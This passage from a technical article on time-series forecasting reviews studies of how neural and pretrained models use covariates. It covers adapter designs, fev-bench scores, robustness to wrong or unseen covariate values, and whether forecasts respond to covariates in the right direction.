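| Residual, starting from zero | 3.66 | −11.6% | 38,000 |
| Cross-attention | 4.89 | −7.3% | 113,000 |
| Covariates ignored | 4.89 | +5.7% | 0 |
| Concatenation | 5.70 | 0 | – |

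The gate beat concatenation on all eight datasets. To see how much the result depends on the choice of datasets, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew eight datasets at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gain each time. The gain was between 7% and 19% in 95% of the draws. The gate and scale-and-shift differed by only 0.2%, too little to prefer either.

Concatenation ranked worse on average than ignoring the covariates, but ignoring them gave a 5.7% higher average error. The two results can differ because ranks don't reflect the size of the differences in error. Concatenation had the worse average rank with six of the seven backbones. The exception was CrossLinear, a network built around covariates. Without them, it came last of the seven methods on every dataset, and losses like these raise the average error considerably.

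### Why concatenation did so badly

With concatenation, past covariates join the target's history at the backbone's input, but future covariates enter there only in TimeXer and TiDE, which have their own inputs for them. In the other five backbones, a small output network takes the finished forecast and the future covariates and computes a new forecast from both. The table is therefore not a clean comparison between covariates at the input and covariates at the output.

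So for five backbones, both methods bring in the future covariates after the backbone has run. An adapter adds its correction to the existing forecast, while the output network has to learn to reproduce that forecast before it can improve on it. This difference may account for much of the accuracy gap. If so, it is better to leave a good forecast intact and learn a correction to it, as *LightGTS-Cov* does with a frozen pretrained model.

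The adapters also beat the covariate inputs that TimeXer and TiDE were designed with. TimeXer had an average rank of 6.12 with its own input and 2.00 with the gate, while TiDE had 5.50 and 3.00. But Zhang and colleagues used default settings throughout, and TiDE ranked slightly better when it predicted raw values than when it predicted the autoencoder's numbers, so a tuned TiDE in its original form might close part of the gap.

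The way covariates were added also changed which backbone ranked best. Without covariates, PatchTST had the best average rank of the seven backbones and CrossLinear the worst. With concatenation, CrossLinear came first and PatchTST fell to fifth. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.05, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A paper that tests a new backbone with only one way of adding covariates may therefore reach a conclusion that another way would reverse.

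### Cross-attention and delayed effects

Cross-attention was not consistently more accurate than the simpler adapters, although it has more than twice as many weights. It lets each forecast step use the covariates of the whole history and forecast period, whereas the simpler adapters use that step's covariates and a summary of the past. Cross-attention had the lowest error of all the methods on district heating, 4.5% below the gate's, but its error was 21% higher than the gate's in the greenhouse and 24% higher on one of the glucose datasets.

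Heat takes time to travel through pipes, so a model of district heating may need the valve settings of earlier steps. In a further experiment that fits this explanation, Zhang and colleagues processed the covariates with a convolution over the preceding steps before passing them to the adapters. The error fell by about 4% on district heating, 7% on wastewater and 8% in the university building, but hardly at all in the greenhouse and on the medical data. The average reduction was 2.2%. Similarly, if the effect of a shop's advertising campaign builds up over weeks, a model with no access to earlier steps of the campaign would miss it.

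### How far these results carry

The reported errors are probably all a little too low, because the same validation series were used both to choose which version of each network to keep and to score it. This is unlikely to explain the adapters' lead, since keeping the best of many scores helps a method more when its scores vary more, and concatenation varied more between random seeds than the adapters did.

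The short horizon is a more serious limit. The models read 256 steps and predicted 16, which is 32 seconds in the anaesthesia data and eight hours in intensive care. A forecast from the target's history alone is often a good starting point for a correction over so few steps, but it may not be over a 28-day retail horizon, and none of the eight datasets comes from retail. None of the covariates was past-only either, so the experiment doesn't show what to do with footfall. Low error also didn't guarantee a sensible response to a changed covariate. On four of the five datasets where Zhang and colleagues could check, the most accurate set-up got the direction of the response right no more often than chance.

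### The covariate tasks in fev-bench

fev-bench has longer horizons, plenty of retail data and past-only covariates, but it compares complete models. Papers disagree on how many of its 100 tasks have covariates. Shchur and colleagues count 46, and Meyer and colleagues count 42. The other four tasks, on restaurant visitors and database queries, have only static covariates. Shchur and colleagues also use the 42 when they measure what covariates contribute.

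Of the 42 tasks, 30 have at least one known-future covariate, and the other 12 have past-only covariates. Energy and retail account for 33 of the 42. The table gives the skill scores for quantile forecasts (higher is better) that Meyer and colleagues report for pretrained models.

| Model | Uses covariates | 42 covariate tasks | All 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | Yes | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| Chronos-2 | Yes | 47.0 | 47.3 |
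| t0, larger model | Yes | 46.2 | 46.7 |
| TiRex-2 | Yes | 44.8 | 45.5 |
| TabPFN-TS | Yes | 42.5 | 41.5 |
| t0, smaller model | Yes | 39.7 | 42.2 |
| CITRAS-FM | Yes | 39.0 | 41.2 |
| Toto-2.0, 1 billion parameters | No | 38.9 | 44.4 |
| TiRex | No | 38.7 | 42.6 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | No | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Chronos-Bolt | No | 35.9 | 38.9 |

On the 42 tasks, every covariate-aware model in Meyer and colleagues' comparison scored higher than every model that ignores covariates, though CITRAS-FM did so by only 0.1 points. Across all 100 tasks, however, Toto-2.0, which can forecast several targets together but takes no covariates, scored higher than five of the nine covariate-aware models.

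These scores don't isolate the effect of the design, because the models also differ in other ways, such as size and training data. TimesFM-3 scores almost 11 points more than TimesFM-2.5 on the covariate tasks, but Google changed more than the treatment of covariates between the two versions. Also, if a model was trained on a task's data, fev-bench replaces its score on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, which ignores covariates. This affects eight tasks for the smaller t0 model and lowers its overall score from 42.9 to 42.2.

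Models trained separately on each task did worse, even when they used covariates. In Ansari and colleagues' comparison, the best of these were CatBoost, a gradient-boosted tree method, for point forecasts and TFT for quantile forecasts. CatBoost was 11.8 points behind Chronos-2, and TFT was 15.1 points behind. In Shchur and colleagues' ranking of 21 models by skill score, CatBoost came tenth and TFT twelfth for point forecasts, while TFT came tenth and CatBoost thirteenth for quantile forecasts.

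Pretrained models took the first nine places in both rankings, and seven of the nine ignore covariates. So over the whole benchmark, pretraining helped more than access to covariates did. But 58 of the 100 tasks have no time-varying covariates, so CatBoost and TFT could not benefit from their main advantage on those tasks.

### Switching covariates off in a pretrained model

A pretrained model allows a cleaner test because the same weights can forecast a task with and without the covariates. Shchur and colleagues ran this test on Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, and Meyer and colleagues ran it on the smaller t0 model.

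| Model | Tasks | Skill without covariates | Skill with covariates | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | All 42 | 40.9 | 47.0 | 10% |
| TabPFN-TS | All 42 | 34.1 | 42.5 | 13% |
| t0, smaller model | 30 with known-future covariates | 36.7 | 43.0 | 10% |
| t0, smaller model | 12 with past-only covariates alone | 32.9 | 35.6 | 4% |

The last column follows from the skill scores. TabPFN-TS can't use past-only covariates, so all of its gain must come from the 30 tasks with known-future covariates. If its forecasts for the other 12 tasks stayed the same, its error on the 30 tasks fell by about 17%.

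TabPFN-TS gained the most partly because its forecast from the target's history alone scored lowest. Without covariates, it would rank below every other model in the previous table. Its large gain is still evidence that using a row for each time step is a good way to take in known-future covariates.

For t0, the gain was 6.3 points with known-future covariates and 2.7 points with past-only ones. Knowing next week's promotions should help more than knowing last week's footfall, because past sales often already reflect the effect of footfall. Meyer and colleagues also estimated how much the gains depend on which tasks are selected, and found ranges of 2.2 to 10.9 points for known-future covariates and 1.0 to 4.2 points for past-only ones.

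The range for known-future covariates is wide because much of the gain comes from a few tasks. On German electricity prices, giving t0 the grid operators' forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output cut its error by 51%. On daily sales at the Rossmann stores, adding data on promotions, holidays and opening days cut it by 43%. On weekly and monthly Walmart sales, adding eight covariates covering prices, events and food-benefit days changed the error by less than 2%.

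The forecasts got worse on 11 of the 30 tasks. The largest rise in error was 15%, on a 15-minute electricity series with weather covariates. The decoy covariates in t0's training evidently did not prevent this, and Meyer and colleagues say that using covariates selectively remains a challenge. A user can forecast a past period with and without the covariates and keep them only if they helped. This takes minutes with a pretrained model, which needs no retraining.

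An on-off test measures how much a model gains from its covariates, but it doesn't show that another design would gain less. It may also overstate the benefit of covariates, because the fair comparison is with the best available model that doesn't use them. Chronos-2 with covariates leads Toto-2.0 by 8.1 points on the 42 tasks. Without them, its lead is about 2 points.

Shchur and colleagues ran a similar test of joint forecasting, in which a model predicts several related targets together. On the 35 tasks with several targets, Chronos-2 scored 55.0 when it forecast them jointly and 54.4 when it forecast each one alone. The model uses the same attention between series in both tests, but it helped far more when some of the series were covariates.

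### Three uses of the weather at new solar plants

*Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories* (Longarini, Rongoni and colleagues, 2026) compares pretrained models that handle weather data in three ways. TiRex and Moirai 2.0 take in only the target. TimesFM-2.5 does too, but a linear regression on the weather supplements its forecast. Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS process the weather together with the target.

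Longarini and colleagues forecast the daily output of 440 solar installations in Australia, Britain and the United States from each plant's first day of operation. A new plant has no history, so they simulated one from the plant's specifications and past weather. In one test, the models forecast a whole year from the simulated history alone. In another, the models forecast 15 days at a time, with real measurements added to the history as they came in. The table shows the mean absolute error in kilowatt-hours per day per kilowatt of capacity.

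| Use of the weather | Model | Simulated history only | Real measurements added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moirai 2.0 | 1.30 | 1.11 |
| None | TiRex | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| Added linear regression | TimesFM-2.5 | 1.06 | 0.60 |
| Processed with the target | Chronos-2 | 1.02 | 0.54 |
| Processed with the target | TabPFN-TS | 1.02 | 0.51 |

Once real measurements were available, the linear regression accounted for most of the improvement. With it, TimesFM-2.5's error was more than 40% lower than that of the models without weather, and joint processing lowered the error by another 10% to 14%. TimesFM-2.5 is probably not much better than TiRex at forecasting from the target alone, since it scored slightly lower than TiRex on fev-bench's covariate tasks, where neither used covariates. Its lead over the models without weather therefore comes mostly from the weather data.

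The comparison between the regression and joint processing is less certain. The two approaches use different pretrained models, and Longarini and colleagues ran the experiment with a single random seed. TabPFN-TS also received static covariates, such as the tilt of the panels, which may explain its small lead over Chronos-2. All the models that used weather data received the weather that actually occurred, which makes them look more accurate than they would be with predicted weather, especially in the year-long forecast.

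Solar output also follows sunshine closely and almost proportionally, which suits a linear regression. The regression would probably fall further behind where covariates interact.

With only a simulated history, the three models that used the weather had errors within 4% of one another. These errors probably came mainly from differences between the simulated plant and the real one, which no treatment of the weather can remove. Prophet, with the weather as extra regressors, did slightly better than all three, with an error of 1.01.

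## What happens when covariates are wrong, missing or outside the range seen?

In most comparisons in the previous section, the models received correct covariates with ordinary values. In practice, a shop may cancel a planned promotion, a weather feed may stop, or a manager may want a forecast for a discount that the shop has never offered. In such cases, a model can forecast worse with its covariates than without them.

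### Covariates that are themselves forecasts

If the shop forecasts footfall and enters that forecast as a known value, the sales forecast leaves out the error in the footfall figure, so its range is too narrow.

The shop's ordinary deviations in sales have a standard deviation of 10 units. Suppose footfall alone would produce a standard deviation of 8 and chance alone 6 (variances add up, and 8² + 6² = 10²). A model that treats footfall as known allows only for chance, so its 80% range extends 7.7 units either side of the forecast. If the footfall figure is only the long-run average, sales still vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 10 units, and they fall within the range on only 56% of days.

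*When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* measures this effect on the three pipelines from the first section. Five pretrained models first forecast the target and the covariate jointly from their histories, then ran again with their own median forecast of the covariate as a known-future covariate. The table shows Chronos-2's quantile loss (lower is better) and the share of outcomes inside its 80% range.

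| Task | Joint forecast | One predicted path treated as known | 100 possible paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity load from temperature | 0.968, 69% | 1.062, 46% | 1.032, 66% |
| Wind power from wind speed | 0.828, 72% | 0.926, 46% | 0.888, 65% |
| Rossmann sales from customer count | 0.459, 77% | 0.507, 37% | 0.469, 74% |

The loss rose and coverage fell for all five models on all three tasks. For wind power, the mean absolute error (MAE) improved for every model even though coverage fell sharply, to 26% for TimesFM-3. A user who checks only the MAE would conclude that the extra step had helped.

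The last column shows a partial remedy, which is to draw 100 possible covariate paths, forecast the target under each and pool the results. This restored much of the coverage but required 100 runs. For Chronos-2, the joint forecast was still better on every task, so the simplest choice is often to leave the covariate's future blank.

### A reliable history followed by bad values

A model that infers a covariate's effect from its history also infers how much to rely on it. The same study tested what happens when that reliance is misplaced. The researchers generated a target and a covariate that share a slowly changing hidden influence, then replaced some or all of the covariate with an unrelated series that had similar statistical properties. The table shows the mean absolute error over eight future steps.

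| Model | No covariate | Reliable throughout | Unrelated throughout | Reliable history, unrelated future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.802 | 0.589 | 0.800 | 1.259 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.797 | 0.580 | 0.796 | 1.271 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.796 | 0.585 | 0.797 | 1.232 |
| t0 | 0.808 | 0.599 | 0.803 | 1.151 |
| CITRAS-FM | 0.802 | 0.694 | 0.801 | 0.865 |
| Classical state-space model | 0.791 | 0.582 | 0.794 | 1.238 |

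When a covariate became useless only at forecast time, most models' errors rose by more than 40% compared with having no covariate. A covariate that was useless from the start did no harm, because the history showed that it was useless.

The classical model in the last row, fitted to each history separately, failed just as badly, so the problem isn't specific to neural networks. Any method that learns from a history in which the covariate was reliable will also rely on its future values. CITRAS-FM was affected least, but it had also gained least from the reliable covariate (13%, against 27% for Chronos-2).

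The advice to train on archived weather forecasts rather than measurements therefore also applies to the history a user gives a pretrained model. The model can then rely less on the covariate if the past forecasts were inaccurate.

### Training with covariates switched off

A team that trains its own model can prepare it for bad inputs. Hu and Ai propose using exogenous dropout during training. At each step, it gives every covariate a 30% chance of being set to zero over its entire length, past and future. It divides the remaining covariates by 0.7 to keep the average input the same. At prediction time, the model receives all covariates unchanged.

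Dropout makes a model rely less on any one covariate. If the shop trained a linear model with dropout on standardised inputs, the model would learn a promotion effect of 28 units (0.7 × 40) instead of 40. It would underestimate the effect of every real promotion by 12 units, but its error on a cancelled promotion would be 28 units instead of 40. A neural network is more flexible and need not lose as much accuracy.

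Hu and Ai tested five networks on the five electricity markets that the N-BEATSx experiments used. They damaged the covariates in three ways, over both the history and the forecast period:

- They added random noise as large as the covariate's own variation.
- They shifted the covariates in time by 3 to 24 hours, as a time-zone mistake might.
- They set every covariate to zero.

The table shows how much higher or lower each network's squared error was than that of PatchTST, which reads only the target. DAG is an existing network that models correlations over time and between series, and BoundEx is Hu and Ai's own design.

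| Network | Dropout | Correct covariates | Noisy | Shifted | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | No | −28% | +32% | +25% | +24% |
| DAG | Yes | −26% | +3% | −8% | −4% |
| TimeXer | No | −18% | +34% | +19% | +28% |
| TimeXer | Yes | −17% | +25% | +7% | +13% |
| iTransformer | No | +16% | +62% | +61% | +52% |
| iTransformer | Yes | +10% | +31% | +31% | +35% |
| BoundEx | No | −17% | +29% | +1% | +28% |
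| BoundEx | Yes | −12% | +11% | −1% | +4% |

Dropout removed most of the damage for DAG and barely reduced its accuracy when the covariates were correct. Raising the dropout rate to 70% made DAG even more robust. Its error with noisy covariates was then 6% below PatchTST's, but its advantage with correct covariates shrank from 28% to 22%.

BoundEx was a test of whether a special architecture could do the same job. It blends a forecast representation that ignores the covariates with one that uses them, and a learned gate sets the proportions. The gate hardly reacted when all the covariates were missing, averaging 0.60 compared with 0.73 when they were correct, although in principle it could have closed to exclude them. Gates gave the lowest errors in the previous section's comparison of covariate adapters, but that is not evidence that they protect a model from faulty data.

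The results look better than they are. When every covariate is missing, DAG with dropout still beats PatchTST by 4%, so part of its lead must come from handling the target's own history better, not from covariates. Success on the missing-data test is also unsurprising, because the test is an extreme form of what dropout does in training. On weather data recorded every ten minutes, DAG's advantage over PatchTST under time shifts fell from 19% to 13% with dropout. Hu and Ai did not test pretrained models, whose users cannot change the training anyway.

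### Values that the history does not contain

*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a covariate is correct but takes a value the model has never seen. Real data are poorly suited to this test because nobody records, for example, what sales would have been under a different plan. The benchmark therefore uses 37,665 tasks built around 100 series from simulators of a data centre, a power grid, a road junction and a water network.

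Each simulator was run once under normal conditions to get a realistic series. Events were then added using formulas written to describe how the target responds to between one and five covariates. During an event, each covariate moves to between 0.1 and 8 times its normal value, and the target moves by the amount the formula gives. At least the first 40% of every history has no events, so a model can learn the normal pattern. Each history has two possible futures. In one, the covariates repeat their values from a past event. In the other, each covariate goes beyond its past range, typically to a multiple of its normal value that is 5 to 12 higher than the largest so far.

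The skill score here measures improvement over a forecast that simply repeats the last value of the target.

| Forecaster | Repeated values | Unseen values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Every forecaster did much worse on unseen values. Skill ranged from 48% to 85% on repeated values and from −7% to 50% on unseen ones. The two best were general-purpose language models, which received the numbers as text. They took several minutes per forecast, while most of the pretrained forecasters took under half a second. Of these, TimesFM-3 held up fairly well, with skill of about 42% on unseen values.

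XGBoost's collapse is no surprise, since trees cannot extrapolate. A straight line can, which makes the collapse of linear regression more puzzling.

### Why the straight line failed

A straight line extrapolates well only if the effect is roughly proportional, and many effects in WhatIf-Bench are steeply curved. In the traffic simulator, multiplying the vehicles' braking setting by f divides the speed at one detector by f^0.4. The table compares the true speeds with a straight line fitted to a history containing f = 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

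| Multiple | True speed, % of normal | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 89 |
| 2 | 76 | 82 |
| 4 | 57 | 67 |
| 6 | 49 | 52 |
| 8 | 44 | 37 |
| 16 | 33 | −23 |
| 20 | 30 | −53 |

The line fits tolerably within the range of the history, but at a covariate value of 16 it predicts a negative speed. At 20 it misses by 83 points, while repeating the normal speed would miss by only 70. A model that uses the covariate can therefore have negative skill, meaning that it does worse than a baseline that ignores the covariate.

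Another problem with the traffic simulator is that lowering a setting moves the target in the same direction as raising it. Halving the braking setting, for example, slows traffic just as raising it does. A line can pass through both the normal speed and a single past event, but no line fits well when there are events on both sides of normal. On the traffic tasks, linear regression's skill on repeated values fell from 80% with the fewest events to 5% with the most.

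Several covariates also move together in each event, which makes their separate effects hard to learn. Suppose the shop always sends out leaflets with a promotion, and the two together add 60 units. The history fits a promotion effect of 40 and a leaflet effect of 20 just as well as the reverse. Both versions forecast 60 extra units for another ordinary promotion, but if the shop triples the leaflets, the first forecasts 100 and the second 140. In WhatIf-Bench, going from one covariate to five raised linear regression's skill on repeated values from 37% to 56%, but lowered it on unseen values from 12% to −50%. The language models also did worse on unseen values, with Claude's skill falling from 75% to 19%.

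The regression was also very simple, predicting each step from that step's covariates alone, with no past values of the target. Ashok and colleagues tried versions with recent target values and other features, and picked the best ones on the test data, which inflates their scores. Linear regression still reached only 0.2% on unseen values, and XGBoost 15.8%, so the missing history was clearly not the main problem.

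Regression can still extrapolate in some cases. In the water network, where the effects are gentle and events only raise the covariates, linear regression reached a skill of 33% on unseen values when the history held many events. The unseen values in WhatIf-Bench are also extreme. A shop that has tried discounts of up to 20% and plans one of 30% has an easier problem than a road planner who has tried multiples up to 8 and wants to know about 20. But the benchmark leaves out random noise in the effects and useless covariates, both of which would make real problems harder.

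Ashok and colleagues also describe an earlier, simpler test by Berthelier and colleagues (2026) of whether Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS pick up basic relations between a covariate and a target. The target was a copy of the covariate, a sum, an aggregate or a quadratic function. The two models behaved differently even on these relations, so a pretrained forecaster may miss a simple effect.

### Treatments that have never happened before

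Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *CovNovBench*, distinguish three ways a covariate can differ from its past values. A numerical covariate can leave its past range, as with a higher dose of a familiar drug. A patient can also switch from one treatment to another, or start treatment for the first time.

One benchmark has 88,476 series from four sources: simulated tumours under chemotherapy and radiotherapy, the flow of German rivers predicted from gauges upstream, blood pressure in intensive care, and a partly simulated version of the intensive-care data. It was used to test six pretrained models without further training. In 52 of 54 comparisons, a model's error was higher when the covariates went outside familiar values than when they stayed within them on the same dataset. On the river data, every model's error grew as the upstream flow moved further outside its past range.

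The worst results came from tumour patients starting their first treatment, where errors were 24 to 57 times as large as for familiar treatments. Part of that ratio comes from the scoring, which divides each error by the typical size of past changes in the target. An untreated tumour grows smoothly, so a sudden response to treatment is very large by comparison.

But much of this failure is unavoidable. If the shop has never run a promotion, its promotion flag is zero throughout the history, so no architecture could learn from that history whether a promotion adds 5 units or 40. A global model can learn the effect from other shops, and Pan and colleagues suggest giving pretrained models examples of other series in which the new treatment occurred, or a written description of its expected effect.

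### A covariate that reacts to the target

If a shop discounts in weak weeks, a regression underestimates the effect of its promotions, as described in the section on classical models. Neural forecasters have the same problem. If people adjust a covariate strongly enough in response to the target, a model can even learn the covariate's effect with the wrong sign.

Suppose a drug raises a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, and doctors give it only when the pressure has dropped to 60. The records then show a pressure of 70 with the drug and 90 without it. A model fitted to these records learns to associate the drug with a pressure 20 points lower. For a patient at 90 who is given the drug, it may forecast 70 instead of the correct 100.

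Including the patient's recent blood pressure in the model's input helps, but the model may still learn the drug's effect backwards. In a test on past data, the model also receives the doses recorded over the forecast period. A dose given in hour six indicates that the pressure fell shortly before, which the model could not infer from the history before the forecast. This leakage makes the forecasts more accurate, so the model can have a low error even if it has learned the effect backwards.

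Zhang and colleagues tested whether forecasts respond to covariates in the right direction. They listed 21 effects whose direction is known (for example, opening a greenhouse vent cools the air). For each effect, they used a trained model to forecast the same period twice, once with the recorded covariates and once with the relevant covariate moved up or down by a tenth of its distribution. They then measured how often the forecast moved in the right direction, where guessing would score 0.5, and left out cases where it barely moved.

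| Dataset | Example of a known effect | Lowest and highest score among the designs |
|---|---|---|
| District heating | Opening a valve raises the flow | 0.88 to 0.99 |
| Greenhouse | Opening a vent cools the air | 0.41 to 0.61 |
| University building | A higher heating setting warms the room | 0.44 to 0.53 |
| Anaesthesia | More propofol lowers blood pressure | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| Intensive care | Norepinephrine raises blood pressure | 0.21 to 0.52 |

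Every design averaged between 0.46 and 0.59 across the five datasets. On the anaesthesia data, cross-attention got the direction wrong 85% of the time, far worse than guessing, which suggests it learned the doctors' reactions rather than the drugs' effects. District heating was the exception because its valves act directly on the flow, so the recorded data already move in the right direction.

A shop that fixes its promotions a month ahead largely avoids the problem, because the promotions cannot react to next week's sales.

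### Telling the model which way an effect goes

Since the usual training rewards only accuracy on what actually happened, Zhang and colleagues added a second term to the training loss:

loss = forecast error + 0.1 × (change in the wrong direction / total change)

One training method raises a covariate by a random amount at each step, forecasts again and compares the two forecasts. It adds a loss term based on the fraction of the total change that goes the wrong way. For example, if a deeper discount should raise sales but changes a shop's three daily forecasts by +30, −10 and +20 units, the fraction is 10/60, or about 0.17. The term is zero if every forecast moves the right way. The method requires knowing only the direction of the covariate's effect, and it leaves the network's architecture unchanged.

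They supplied 12 of the 21 directions this way. The score for each rose above 0.99, including one for a greenhouse vent that had been 0.196. The models also responded correctly when a covariate went down, although training had only raised it. The typical forecast error did not change.

But apart from dopamine's, the drug effects without a supplied direction stayed below chance, and some moved further from the truth. The term also doesn't constrain the size of an effect, so a model could satisfy it by forecasting that a promotion adds one unit. Because it would enforce a wrong direction as firmly as a right one, it suits effects that an expert is sure about, such as a vent cooling a greenhouse. A shop that isn't sure whether a promotion today reduces sales tomorrow couldn't use it for that effect.

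### Is the model at fault, or the data?

Fitting a simple method to the same history is one way to check whether a pretrained model has missed a relation that the data contain.

*When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* applies this check to delayed effects. In one experiment, the target was an exact copy of the covariate from eight steps earlier. The forecast covered eight steps, so the covariate's history already contained every value to be forecast. A sparse linear regression had an error of 0.001. Given the same history, four of the five pretrained models had errors close to 0.8, about the same as without the covariate. Only Chronos-2 made much use of the relation. Chronos-2 cuts series into patches just as t0 does, so patches alone can't explain the difference, and the training data are a more likely cause. A user who knows that advertising takes eight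 days to work can shift the advertising column by eight days before passing it to the model, so the model doesn't have to find the delay.

Useless covariates can also make forecasts worse. In tests that added irrelevant series, TiRex-2's error rose with the first one, and the errors of Chronos-2 and t0 rose once there were many. TimesFM-3 was almost unaffected, so the harm comes from the models rather than the data and is avoidable. Adding exact copies of a useful covariate also steadily increased Chronos-2's error, which is a good reason to delete duplicate columns before forecasting.

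When a forecaster gets the direction of a covariate's effect wrong, the cause is mostly the data. Zhang and colleagues varied the prediction space, how covariates enter the model and how it handles their past values, and none of these changes brought the average much above chance. A hospital can't give drugs at random to get better records, but a shop can choose some of its promotion days at random, so that slow days are no more likely than busy ones to have a promotion.
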